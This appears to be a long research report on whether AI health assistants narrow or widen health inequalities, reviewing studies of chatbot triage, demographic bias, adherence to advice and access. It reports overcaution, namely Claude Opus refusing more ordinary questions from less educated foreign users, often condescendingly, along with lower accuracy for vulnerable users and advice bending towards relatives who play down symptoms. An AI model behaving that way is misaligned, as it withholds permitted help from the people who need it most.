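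Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the study, blames most of the failure on the conversations. Users tended to give details a little at a time and often did not know which ones mattered. The replies mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart, and some users ignored a correct diagnosis.

In one scenario, two participants described the same kind of stroke, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised immediate medical attention. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

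The Oxford team counts cases like this as slight variations in the question, but the second message also left out a medical fact. A severe headache that starts suddenly is a classic warning sign of a bleed, so a doctor would ask how it began. The participant may not have known this mattered.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the gap between what a patient first says and a properly described case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. An assistant that waits for a full description leaves this work to the patient, and people who rarely get appointments have had much less practice at it than people who have seen specialists for years.

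The reply can also be hard to use. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models advise patients on what care they need, describes an exchange with a user who feels dizzy. The model asked the right question, but put it at the end of a reply full of medical information, where a dizzy person could easily miss it.

Neither Oxford nor Science News compares the participants by education. Education probably makes a difference, since the task rewards people who can write a complete account and judge a complicated reply, but it may help less than expected. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople, all students or graduates, rated chatbots' answers to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians saw clear differences between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The laypeople also found ChatGPT's answers harder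 to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With so few raters this is only suggestive, but if it holds more widely, people who have difficulty reading would get the least from the best answers.

### Trials with real patients

Bean's participants acted out symptoms they did not have. Two later trials studied people preparing for their own appointments.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers offered a free chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the patients who had booked with participating doctors. Only 17 per cent of the patients offered the chatbot used it. Users were more often young, male, employed or new to the hospital.

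Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription (the usual rate was 87 per cent) and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test (the usual rate was 23 per cent). Chen and colleagues estimate the effects at 27 and 16 points for those who used it. These changes match the chatbot's advice, which attached warnings to most mentions of medicines but recommended tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time.

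It is unclear whether patients were better off as a result. Doctors in China often prescribe too many antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but some patients may have gone without medicines they needed. Doctors said that patients with access described their symptoms more clearly and understood their condition better. The patients were less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though several of these survey estimates are imprecise.

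The effects did not spread to the same doctors' other patients who had not used the chatbot. Chen and colleagues conclude that unequal access could lead directly to unequal benefits. The effects were also largely absent among doctors who emphasised their own authority, so two patients could bring the same advice from the chatbot and receive different treatment from their doctors.

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Google researchers Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether the user or the assistant leads the conversation. They studied 802 American adults who used the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026. All talked to the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For some users it only answered questions, while for others hidden instructions made it guide them through preparing for a doctor's visit.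 Afterwards, 74 per cent of the guided users felt prepared, compared with 57 per cent of the others. Clinicians who did not know the study's design judged the preparation comprehensive in 67 per cent of guided sessions and 51 per cent of unguided ones.

Patients' ratings of a session did not correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings of it. As with the students and graduates who rated chatbots' answers, patients' satisfaction was a poor guide to the quality of the help they received.

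Tan and colleagues examined whether age and sex affected how people rated their session, but they did not examine education or income. Participants had to speak English, own an Android phone and use a health app. Of the 5,960 people who joined, only 1,656 started a conversation, and more than 40 per cent of the conversations in the analysis ended early. The results therefore describe people who are fairly comfortable with this kind of technology.

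### The same question from a different person

Researchers can also keep the question the same and change only the description of the person asking it. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, did this with GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B. They placed a short biography of a user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 on common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. The biographies differed in the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The researchers compared the answers with those the same models gave without a biography.

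On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Accuracy dropped most when it described someone who was both. The models did much better on the science questions, where the gaps were smaller and GPT-4's were small enough to be due to chance.

Claude Opus also refused to answer more often, declining almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent of questions that came without a biography. GPT-4 hardly ever refused. The researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 44 per cent of them. The topics it declined for some users included anatomy, women's health and drugs.

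These were not medical consultations, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that their biographies were caricatures. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, but assistants increasingly have such information without the user typing it. The researchers point to ChatGPT's memory, which stores details from earlier conversations. Newer health products can also read medical records.

In a larger test published in 2025, Omar and colleagues took 1,000 emergency department cases and wrote 32 versions of each, changing the description of the patient but none of the clinical facts. They gave every version to nine models. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments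 about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, and advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients than for those on low and middle incomes. These patterns appeared in all nine models.

More treatment is not always better, so the extra invasive procedures may have been as harmful as the missing scans. The income result is closer to Tudor Hart's law, because patients with identical symptoms got better investigation if they were rich.

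Other tests have had mixed results on how common such differences are. UCLA Health's *Conversational artificial intelligence/large language model can accurately diagnose and triage health conditions* summarises an early study which found that GPT-4's diagnoses and advice on urgency did not vary by race or ethnicity. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan and found biases by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, but fewer by education. Qwen, for example, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and recommended less pain medication for women. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that bias by gender and by race or ethnicity was especially common, so the GPT-4 result looks like an exception.

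Most of this work uses case descriptions like those clinicians write, but members of the public seldom state their income or race when they ask about a rash. They give other clues, such as spelling and tone. Gourabathina, Gerych, Pan and Ghassemi therefore introduced typing errors and informal wording without changing the clinical facts, and concluded that non-clinical information shapes models' clinical decisions. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) builds on that work by comparing how such changes affect models and human decision makers. If spelling alters the advice, it will most affect people who write little or are writing in their second language.

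### Questions in other languages

Most of the tests described here used English, but most of the health conversations in Microsoft's Copilot data were in other languages. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used only English questions, even for non-native speakers. Mahdi plans further studies in other languages.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey*, cite evaluations in which answers in languages other than English were substantially less accurate and less consistent. They call this a new digital divide, because people who don't speak English, have trouble with health information or live where care is scarce could gain the most from an assistant but are the most likely to get its least reliable answers.

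They do not say which models or languages the evaluations covered, so the gap may have narrowed in newer models. It also probably varies by language, since developers have far more text to train on in Spanish or Chinese than in a language with a few hundred thousand speakers.

A less accurate answer in someone's own language may still be better than what they would otherwise get. An immigrant who sees a doctor without an interpreter may understand very little of the consultation. DeVerna and colleagues cite evidence from clinics that AI tools can help overcome language barriers and leave patients more satisfied. Someone who speaks some English has to choose between asking in a language they write badly and asking in one the model handles less well.

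### Emergency advice from ChatGPT Health

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, within days of its launch. It was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller GPT-5 model. Unlike most tests of emergency advice, theirs varied the patient as well as the illness.

The team began with 30 scenarios. Three doctors agreed how urgently each patient needed care, choosing between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department. For some borderline cases they accepted two neighbouring levels. The team wrote each scenario in two forms, one that gave only the symptoms and medical history and another that added test results, vital signs such as heart rate, and examination findings.

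They then made 16 versions of each form by varying the patient's race (Black or White) and gender (man or woman), whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance or transport. The team put each of the 960 messages into a new conversation and compared the urgency that ChatGPT Health recommended with the doctors' judgement.

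News reports said that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of emergencies, but that figure comes from only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The supplementary tables to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) show that the asthma scenario produced 28 of the 33 errors. The team also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department all 128 times. Across all six emergencies, it underestimated the urgency in 33 of 192 conversations, or 17 per cent.

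The asthma result in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) is still worrying. ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised the patient to wait. A well-informed user might notice the contradiction, but a frightened one would probably follow the advice.

Race, sex and obstacles to care made no clear difference. Among unambiguous cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, the advice was not urgent enough for 17 per cent of Black patients and 14 per cent of White patients. The figures for women and men were also 17 and 14 per cent. The estimate for race is so imprecise that Black patients could have had from half to more than seven times the same odds of an error as White patients, so the test cannot rule out a serious bias.

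The chatbot's advice changed more often when a conversation mentioned a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13 per cent of these conversations, compared with 3 per cent of the others, mostly towards less urgent care. This could affect people who turn to AI because a doctor dismissed their concerns, since the chatbot may be more likely to agree with the doctor's opinion if they repeat it. That is a guess, because the test covered only the opinions of friends and family.

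The difference was larger between patients who could supply test results and those who could not. The table shows how often ChatGPT Health got the urgency right in the unambiguous cases.

| Correct level of urgency | With results and vital signs | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 66% | 5% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 97% | 89% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 86% | 68% |
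| Go to the emergency department | 44% | 53% |
| All unambiguous cases | 78% | 55% |

Almost all of the 23-point difference comes from false alarms. ChatGPT Health recommended too much urgency in 32 of 240 conversations with test results and 87 of 240 without them. It recommended too little urgency in 21 conversations with results and 22 without. Caution is reasonable when facts are missing, but it leads to more false alarms for people without recent tests, who often find it hard to pay for a visit or take time off work. Patients with test results more often learned that they could safely stay at home.

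ChatGPT Health is meant to show a message directing users to a crisis line when they describe suicidal thoughts. The message appeared in only 41 of 224 conversations across seven such scenarios. In one high-risk scenario, it appeared all 16 times when the user gave only symptoms and never when they added test results. The message's reliability matters especially for uninsured Americans, who ask AI about their mental health more often than insured Americans do.

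The test may underestimate ChatGPT Health because the messages instructed it to choose an urgency level even if it would normally ask questions first. The test may also overestimate the product, because every message was in tidy English with the symptoms and history under separate headings, which is far better organised than what Bean's participants typed. The team did not vary education, income or spelling. OpenAI has also had most of a year since the test to change the product.

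### Free and paid versions

AI companies usually reserve their strongest models, or extensive use of them, for paying customers. None of the studies above compares the free and paid versions of one assistant on health questions, but comparisons between models give indirect evidence of what a subscription might buy.

The 2025 paper *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 descriptions of patients. Each model judged every case ten times, choosing between emergency care, ordinary care and self-care. The small and relatively cheap o1-mini was the most accurate, at 78 per cent. Newer models were no more accurate overall, although those that reason at length before answering were better at recognising cases that needed no doctor. Taking the least urgent of several answers raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, which suggests that the models,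 like ChatGPT Health, erred mostly by recommending more urgent care than patients needed.

On this evidence, people who paid for a larger model in 2025 would not reliably have gotten better advice about when to seek care. Larger models do seem to have been better at factual questions. Llama 3-8B, by far the smallest model in Poole-Dayan's test, answered them less accurately than GPT-4 and Claude Opus. A stronger model might also help someone with five conditions and a dozen medicines more than someone with a sore throat. If so, the free version would serve the sickest users worst, but none of these studies tested that.

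People with a weaker version of an assistant might not notice. The laypeople in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* could hardly tell apart three chatbots that physicians clearly ranked, so they would have had little reason to pay for the best one.

Many people also get AI answers from the summaries in search results, without choosing an assistant. After an emergency visit, one of DeVerna's co-authors searched for a diet for gallstones. The AI summary cited an article from the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital, for a diet that would get rid of them, but the article called the remedy ineffective and risky. He found the error because he opened the article, and someone who trusted the summary might have gone on the diet.

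Access to records may matter more than the choice of model. In the ChatGPT Health test, the same model was right 78 per cent of the time when it had results and 55 per cent when it didn't, a bigger difference than many people would see from upgrading to a better model. For people with no records to connect, a cheap blood-pressure monitor or thermometer would supply some of the missing facts.

### Could the least informed gain the most?

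An assistant can give less informed people worse answers and still help them more, because they have more to learn. Suppose a retired nurse makes the right decision about symptoms 80 per cent of the time without help, and a neighbour with no medical knowledge does so 50 per cent of the time. With an assistant, the nurse reaches 85 per cent and the neighbour 65. The nurse still makes the right decision more often, but the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 20.

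Some evidence supports this view. A person who doesn't recognise the signs of a stroke has the most to gain from being told to go to hospital. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in every textbook emergency, whatever the patient's race or insurance. Newer ChatGPT models are slightly better than laypeople at judging how urgent a case is. The doctors in Chen's trial thought patients with chatbot access explained their symptoms better, which should help most where patients usually find that difficult. DeVerna and colleagues add that an assistant can explain a diagnosis again in simpler words, without the hurry or embarrassment of an appointment.

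These gains depend on the assistant receiving the relevant facts. In the tests of ChatGPT Health and the other ChatGPT models, the researchers supplied those facts, so the results show what a user could learn by describing the problem as well as a doctor would. In Bean's trial, participants had to describe the problem themselves, and chatbot users named the right condition less often than people using other methods. If the least educated participants did better with a chatbot, the others must have done worse by more than the overall gap.

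The Google trial is somewhat encouraging because the same model helped people more when it guided the conversation. People who don't know which symptoms to mention should benefit most from an assistant that asks about them. A repeat of the trial that recorded participants' education could test whether they do.

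## Can people act on the advice they get?

A better conversation can produce better advice, but people still have to follow it. Most advice about symptoms is to stay at home, see a doctor soon or go to hospital now. Each of these takes time or money, which some people can spare more easily than others.

Researchers know little about what people do after consulting a chatbot. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of how people respond to the advice mostly measured what people intended to do. The evidence is better for telephone advice lines, because researchers can trace callers through medical records.

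*Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* (Tran, Gibson and colleagues, 2017) examines whether callers followed the advice they got in 11,088 calls to healthdirect, a public Australian helpline staffed by nurses. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) does the same for London callers to NHS 111, England's line for urgent problems that are not emergencies. The table shows how often callers followed each kind of advice.

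| Advice | Australia, aged 45 and over | London, all ages |
|---|---|---|
| Look after yourself at home | 78% | 81% |
| See a doctor (Australia: within 24 hours) | 65% | 35% |
| Go to the emergency department | 69% | 43% |

The London figure for seeing a doctor is too low because the researchers had records from emergency departments, walk-in centres and out-of-hours GPs, but not from ordinary GP surgeries. A caller who saw their own GP the next morning therefore counted as ignoring the advice.

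### Staying at home

Callers seem to find advice to stay at home the easiest to follow, but both teams counted it as followed if their records showed no later visit. A caller who got worse but could not reach a doctor would therefore be counted as having followed the advice, just like a caller whose cough cleared up.

Self-care also costs money. An assistant can tell a cleaner with flu to rest for three days, but a cleaner without sick pay would lose three days' wages by doing so.

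Poorer people may also take self-care too far. In *Solidarity or Segregation*, an article on ChatGPT Health and American health care, Barnhart and colleagues (2026) point out that some people already ration medicines they cannot afford, including weight-loss drugs. If one of them asked a chatbot about a missed dose, a truthful answer that missing one carries little risk could encourage them to keep skipping doses, which can be fatal for people with diabetes. Barnhart and colleagues present this as a plausible danger and do not claim that anyone has observed it.

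There is firmer evidence that people treat themselves when they cannot get care. In an American survey, 246 of 564 patients said they had taken antibiotics without a prescription at some point. Their reasons included lack of transport, lack of insurance and the price of a visit. The survey came out in 2023, so the habit does not depend on AI health assistants. An assistant could encourage it by suggesting a drug, or discourage it by explaining that antibiotics do nothing for a cold.

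*Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) found that 11 per cent of callers in Yorkshire and the Humber who were told to look after themselves or see a GP went to an emergency department anyway. In Australia the equivalent figure was 7 per cent, and it was higher among people from disadvantaged areas. Some of these callers had probably got worse, and others may have gone because emergency departments are open all night and need no appointment.

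### Seeing a doctor this week

Symptom checkers often tell people to see a doctor. In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026) studied Ada Health's symptom checker, which asks about symptoms, lists likely conditions and suggests where to seek care. CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network, had built it into its app. The checker advised three quarters of the 1,470 adults in the study to see a primary care doctor, mostly within three days.

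Many users sought different care from what they had planned before using the tool. Among those whose later behaviour the researchers could trace, 16 per cent had planned to see a primary care doctor and 42 per cent did, while 50 per cent had planned to see a specialist and 30 per cent did. A panel of doctors judged that 30 per cent of patients with non-emergency problems had originally planned the right kind of care, and that 64 per cent eventually got it.

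The patients in this study faced unusually few obstacles to acting on the advice. They already used the app of CUF, a private health network, and a button beside the advice led to options such as booking a video or telephone consultation. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have changed their plans anyway. The researchers could not tell what happened to 749 people, who neither visited CUF nor answered an email. This group must include people who recovered, but it would also include anyone who couldn't afford the appointment. Even among the people the researchers could trace, only 45 per cent got the kind of care they had planned just after reading the advice.

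In the Australian records, most people whom nurses told to see a doctor within 24 hours did get care, but often late or in a hospital. Nurses gave this advice in 6,384 cases, mostly to people who rang outside office hours. About a third of these patients saw a doctor by the next day, and another third went to an emergency department, which Tran and colleagues also counted as following the advice. A further 1,800 first saw a doctor three or more days later, and only 252 had no recorded care before their next call.

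Patients in rural and remote areas had 41% lower odds of seeing a doctor as advised than patients in big cities, and people in better-off areas followed the advice more often than those in the poorest. Household income made no clear difference after the researchers adjusted for area and other characteristics. The differences between areas fit Tudor Hart's original argument, which was about where doctors choose to work. But Australia subsidises doctors' fees for all residents, so income probably matters more in the United States.

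In Australia, full-time workers were more likely than others to see a doctor as advised, so having a job did not seem to get in the way. But full-time workers over 45 may be in better health or have paid leave, and the study could miss the difficulties of younger people on hourly pay. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed patients linked their use of AI to difficulty taking leave, long waits and distance. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks chatbots whether an ailment is worth time off. She benefits if the chatbot tells her it can wait, but she still has to find the time if it tells her to see a doctor.

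Lack of money can also stop people from acting on advice. Nearly a third of the poorest Americans who had recently asked AI about their health did so partly because they couldn't pay for a doctor, so advice to see one leaves them with the same problem. The number of people in this position may be growing. Barnhart and colleagues cite a projection by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, that 4.8 million more Americans would be uninsured in 2026 if enhanced insurance subsidies lapsed, as they did at the end of 2025.

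Poorer people do not seem less willing to see a doctor. *Health Information Seeking From an Intelligent Web-Based Symptom Checker* surveyed users of the American tool Buoy and found that 76 per cent meant to follow its recommendations. Black users had 2.4 times the odds of White users of planning to discuss the results with a clinician, and people earning over $50,000 had lower odds than those earning less. People with a regular provider were also more likely to plan that conversation, perhaps because the others had no clinician to talk to.

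### Going to hospital now

Failing to follow advice is most dangerous when the advice is to seek emergency care. In the Australian study, nurses told 1,638 patients to go to an emergency department immediately, and 514 did not go to an emergency department or any other hospital service within a day. Of these, 152 saw a doctor that day or the next, and 282 first saw one three or more days later. The odds of going were 0.67 times as high for rural and remote patients as for city patients, although the records missed some small rural hospitals.

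Among patients whom nurses sent to hospital, those with very high psychological distress had only 0.42 times the odds of going that those with low distress had. They were not calling about trivial things, as 19 per cent of them had uncontrolled diabetes, compared with under 7 per cent of the other patients.

In London, a third of the patients whom NHS 111 told to go to an emergency department did not turn up at any urgent service. Emergency care is free, so the price of treatment cannot explain this. Some patients must have felt better, and Nakubulwa and colleagues suspect that NHS 111 sometimes overstates the urgency, so ignoring its advice can be sensible in those cases.

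Evidence on symptom checkers is thinner. In an American survey cited in *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, 14 of the 26 people a checker had told to go to an emergency department said they went. A participant in *Unveiling Usage Patterns and Explaining Usage of Symptom Checker Apps* got the same advice, had no chance to see a doctor and worried all day, then waited until the next day because the symptoms had eased a little. Earlier research cited in *Exploring Laypersons’ Experiences With a Mobile Symptom Checker App* found that users rejected advice they could not follow at the time, for instance because it was out of hours.

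False alarms, which ChatGPT Health gave more often to users without test results, probably do more harm to people with little money. An insured office worker loses an afternoon to a needless hospital trip, but an uninsured worker can be left with a large bill and may then ignore the next warning, even if it is right.

A GP can help a patient decide whether to believe an alarm, and poorer patients seem to have less of that help. *Socioeconomic inequality and access to emergency care*, a British study, found that GPs or similar practitioners had referred 14.7 per cent of emergency department patients from the least deprived areas but only 4.7 per cent of those from the most deprived. Other medical staff, such as those in outpatient clinics, had referred about 7 per cent of patients from the least deprived areas and 14 per cent from the most deprived. The combined rates are much closer, at roughly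 22 and 18 per cent, so people in deprived areas do get referrals, but seldom from a family doctor who knows them.

### Advice that draws on medical records

Assistants that read medical records can give more specific advice, but only to people who have records. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) compared five American products in April 2026.

| Assistant | What it can draw on | Terms of access |
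|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (OpenAI) | Medical records, wellness apps | Free |
| Claude for Healthcare (Anthropic) | Records, lab results, wearable devices | Paid subscription |
| Copilot Health (Microsoft) | Records, wearable devices | Waiting list, with a subscription planned |
| One Medical Health AI (Amazon) | Records | Membership of Amazon's clinics, with some pay-per-visit options |
| Verily Me (Alphabet) | Records, photos of meals | Free |

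Two of the five assistants were free, and Verily Me included a review of the user's records by licensed clinicians. Price is therefore not the main obstacle to using a record-linked assistant. People still need a useful medical record and a portal account, which usually come from regular contact with a doctor. Wearable devices such as the Apple Watch add heart rate and sleep data for people who can afford one.

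OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026), a set of policy proposals, argues for stronger rights to one's own records because without access to a patient's data AI "lacks the complete picture" it needs to give meaningful personal support. Those rights would help patients whose hospitals are slow to release data, but they would do little for someone whose high blood pressure no doctor has ever measured. An assistant could even mistake a nearly empty record for a sign of good health.

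Georgia Tech researchers analysed 21 AI health tools, including wearable devices and chatbots, and concluded that this kind of care assumes a patient who is "affluent, able-bodied, tech-savvy, and always available".

AI health assistants can also use what people tell them. OpenAI describes a mother who had spent 31 years looking for an explanation of her daughter's condition. A service built on its technology took a long symptom history from the family in their own words and put them in touch with a doctor, who diagnosed a rare genetic syndrome within a month. This is a single success that the company chose to publicise. People without records can also give a history, but it takes them more effort, and the result depends on how well they describe what happened.

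### Is a chatbot for the poor better than nothing?

Barnhart and colleagues fear that health care will split into two tiers, in which some people see clinicians who use AI and others have only a chatbot. They use the term "solidarity gap" for the difference between the ideal of sharing the costs and benefits of care and the uneven reality. They expect chatbots to widen this gap by making unmet need look met. Politicians who believe that people in a town without a doctor can ask ChatGPT may feel less pressure to fund a clinic. The hospital closures and lack of insurance they describe are well documented, but the effect on politicians is a risk they anticipate.

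Goodridge and a co-author warned in the Guardian in January 2026 that poor patients would get software instead of doctors. Doctors who treat marginalised patients wrote in The Nation (2026) that "magical thinking" about AI could distract from the economic crisis hurting those patients.

It can be hard to say which tier someone is in. *Can AI Help Make Homeless Californians Healthier?* (Kendall, 2026) reports that Akido Labs, a Californian company, planned to use its AI model with homeless people in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model suggests questions for outreach workers to ask, and a doctor signs off remotely. Few people with good insurance would accept this in place of an appointment, but it may be the most medical attention a homeless person has had in years.

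The main reply to the critics is that many people would realistically get no advice at all without AI. OpenAI concedes that AI "will not, on its own, reopen a shuttered hospital" but says it can help people get by in the meantime. This argument is strongest for uninsured Americans and weaker in England and Australia, where anyone can ring a public advice line. The Australian records also show that nearly everyone a nurse told to see a doctor eventually got some care.

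OpenAI also cites a study of more than 155,000 adults who were eligible for PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. People who used a chatbot offering information and reminders started the medicine at three times the rate of those who did not, and they kept 66 per cent of their appointments, compared with 54 per cent for non-users. Four in five users came from racial and ethnic minorities. People who choose to talk to a chatbot about PrEP are probably already more interested in taking it, which would explain part of the difference. The patients also had access to a clinic, so the result supports using assistants alongside care but provides little evidence about using them in its place.

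The two sides are partly answering different questions. A chatbot could help an uninsured woman this year and also make it less likely that her town has a clinic in ten years. Testing the first claim requires a trial that offers an assistant to randomly chosen people without a regular doctor, then measures whether they got the care they needed, how many ended up in hospital and how many skipped medicines. Barnhart and colleagues also want to judge these tools by reductions in unmet need rather than by how much people use them. Testing the second claim requires a longer comparison between places where insurers or health services adopt assistants for poorer patients and similar places where they do not. The critics would have a strong case if the places that adopted assistants cut more clinic hours and doctors' posts, but a weak one if clinics there stayed open and unmet need fell.

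### Competition for appointments

An assistant could also harm people who never use it. Suppose 60 better-off and 60 worse-off patients want one of a practice's 100 weekly appointments, and each group normally gets 50. If an assistant helps the better-off patients describe their symptoms more persuasively, they might get 56, leaving 44 for the others. Six more worse-off patients would then have to wait, even though nobody denied them the tool. Worse-off patients could instead gain if they used the assistant and had been describing their symptoms badly before.

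Assistants may make patients more assertive. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that, in the Gallup survey, 46 per cent of Americans who had recently used AI for health said it made them more confident in talking to a provider. In the Chinese hospital trial, patients with access to a chatbot had more diagnostic tests, which are also in limited supply.

An assistant could also have the opposite effect, because reassuring 20 of those 120 patients would leave enough appointments for everyone else. Evidence on total demand is mixed. In a study of 158,000 consultations with Buoy, cited in *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, 32 per cent of users planned less urgent care afterwards and 4 per cent planned more urgent care, though these were only intentions. In *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative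 Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, 22 per cent of respondents said they had postponed a doctor's visit because AI reassured them, and 25 per cent said they had sought care because AI recommended it.

A survey by the British insurer AXA Health (*AXA research shows AI is driving people to delay care*) found that AI users were about twice as likely as non-users to delay care after digital reassurance, and about twice as likely to seek care they did not need. People who worry about their health may be more likely to use AI, delay care and seek unnecessary care. But some unnecessary demand does seem to come from the advice itself. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) describes a nurse who tried an AI tool while unwell. It advised a blood test, though she was sure she could manage at home.

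In Portugal, the share of patients who looked after themselves hardly changed. The main change was that fewer people saw specialists and more saw primary care doctors. In a country short of primary care doctors, that shift would lengthen waiting times.

None of these studies measured how long other patients waited. The Chinese trial came closest. It found no change in how the same doctors treated their other patients, but that covers only what happened once those patients had an appointment. An ordinary trial could even give a misleading result, because if assistants helped their users to the front of the queue, patients without one would wait longer, and the wider gap between the groups would look like a benefit of the tool. To avoid this, researchers would have to give the assistant to some practices and not others, then compare waiting times for all their patients, rich and poor, including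 those who never opened it.

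## Who is likely to gain most over the next few years?

By 2030 the biggest gains will probably go to people who are short of medical care but comfortable with technology, such as a young worker without insurance who already uses a chatbot. People who are short of care and uncomfortable with technology, such as an older immigrant with little English and no regular doctor, will probably gain least. Trials have not yet measured how assistants affect the health of richer and poorer users, so this is a forecast, and well-informed people disagree about it.

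### Why assistants could narrow the gap

People can use a free chatbot without waiting for a clinician to offer it, unlike a patient portal. Someone without insurance can open one at two in the morning and ask, in Spanish, about a symptom they would be embarrassed to mention to a receptionist.

In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 34 per cent of American adults used chatbots for health. Twenty-two per cent of adults did so partly to get information at little or no cost, 18 per cent to ask about something they were uncomfortable discussing, and 15 per cent to get help deciding whether to see a doctor. Those figures are about 65, 53 and 44 per cent of the adults who use chatbots for health.

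People with the worst alternatives should also gain most from each conversation. An insured patient may get advice a few days before a doctor would have given it, while an uninsured patient may get advice they would never otherwise have heard. In the *NEJM AI* article *I Hope You Are Doing Well*, Amirfar (2026) expects poor patients to benefit last from AI in hospitals, but still expects uninsured people to get clinical guidance that an internet search could not give them.

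Gaps in the use of a new technology can also close quickly. In 2024 American men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. By February 2026, according to Pew, 50 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women had used one, although men were still more likely to do so every day (27 per cent, against 20).

The income gap in using chatbots for health could shrink in the same way, because most of it comes from lower-income people using chatbots less for any purpose. In February, 66 per cent of upper-income Americans and 41 per cent of lower-income ones used a chatbot. Dividing June's figures for health use by these suggests that about 73 per cent of upper-income chatbot users and 68 per cent of lower-income ones ask about their health. If lower-income adults used chatbots at the upper-income rate, and the same 68 per cent of users asked about health, about 45 per cent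 of lower-income adults would use chatbots for health, compared with 48 per cent of upper-income adults. These estimates are rough because the two surveys were four months apart.

### Why they could widen it

Amirfar, an administrator at a Brooklyn hospital whose patients tend to have several illnesses and little money, bases his forecast on what happened there with earlier technology. Small American hospitals trailed large ones by more than 34 percentage points in adopting comprehensive electronic records. After the federal government spent billions on incentives, hospitals serving the poor got basic systems but lagged in the advanced functions. He suggests that people may soon measure inequality by the version number of the model an organisation can afford.

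These precedents concern equipment that hospitals buy, whereas a patient can use a free chatbot whatever the hospital's budget. The lag in advanced functions is more relevant, because it resembles the gap between plain chatbots and those linked to patients' records. Amirfar also notes that 71 per cent of American insurers in a 2025 survey used AI in deciding whether to approve care. An insurer's software may therefore reject a scan that a patient's assistant recommends.

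Many people who don't use chatbots have no plans to start. In Pew's February survey, about seven in ten non-users thought it unlikely that they would use one in the next year, including 40 per cent who thought it not at all likely. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason. In the European Union, 64 per cent of non-users gave having no need for generative AI as their main reason, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). Some of them have a good doctor and are right that they don't need it. Others may not know how chatbots could help them, since 20 per cent of lower-income Americans had heard nothing at all about chatbots, compared with 4 per cent of upper-income Americans.

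Skill and money also affect what users get. In Bean's trial, people often left out facts the chatbot needed. Companies can also reserve their best models for subscribers.

Mesko (2026), in *Health Equity In The AI And Digital Health Era*, thinks AI will very likely improve health equity in the end but might widen the gap for a while first, much as the inverse equity hypothesis predicts. He thinks the improvement depends on health services using the staff time they save to provide better care. If they cut jobs to save money, he expects no improvement for anyone.

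### How much more must poorer users gain?

The hopeful case is mostly about how much each user gains, and the gloomy case is mostly about who uses assistants and how well. One formula combines them:

average gain of a group = uptake × gain per user

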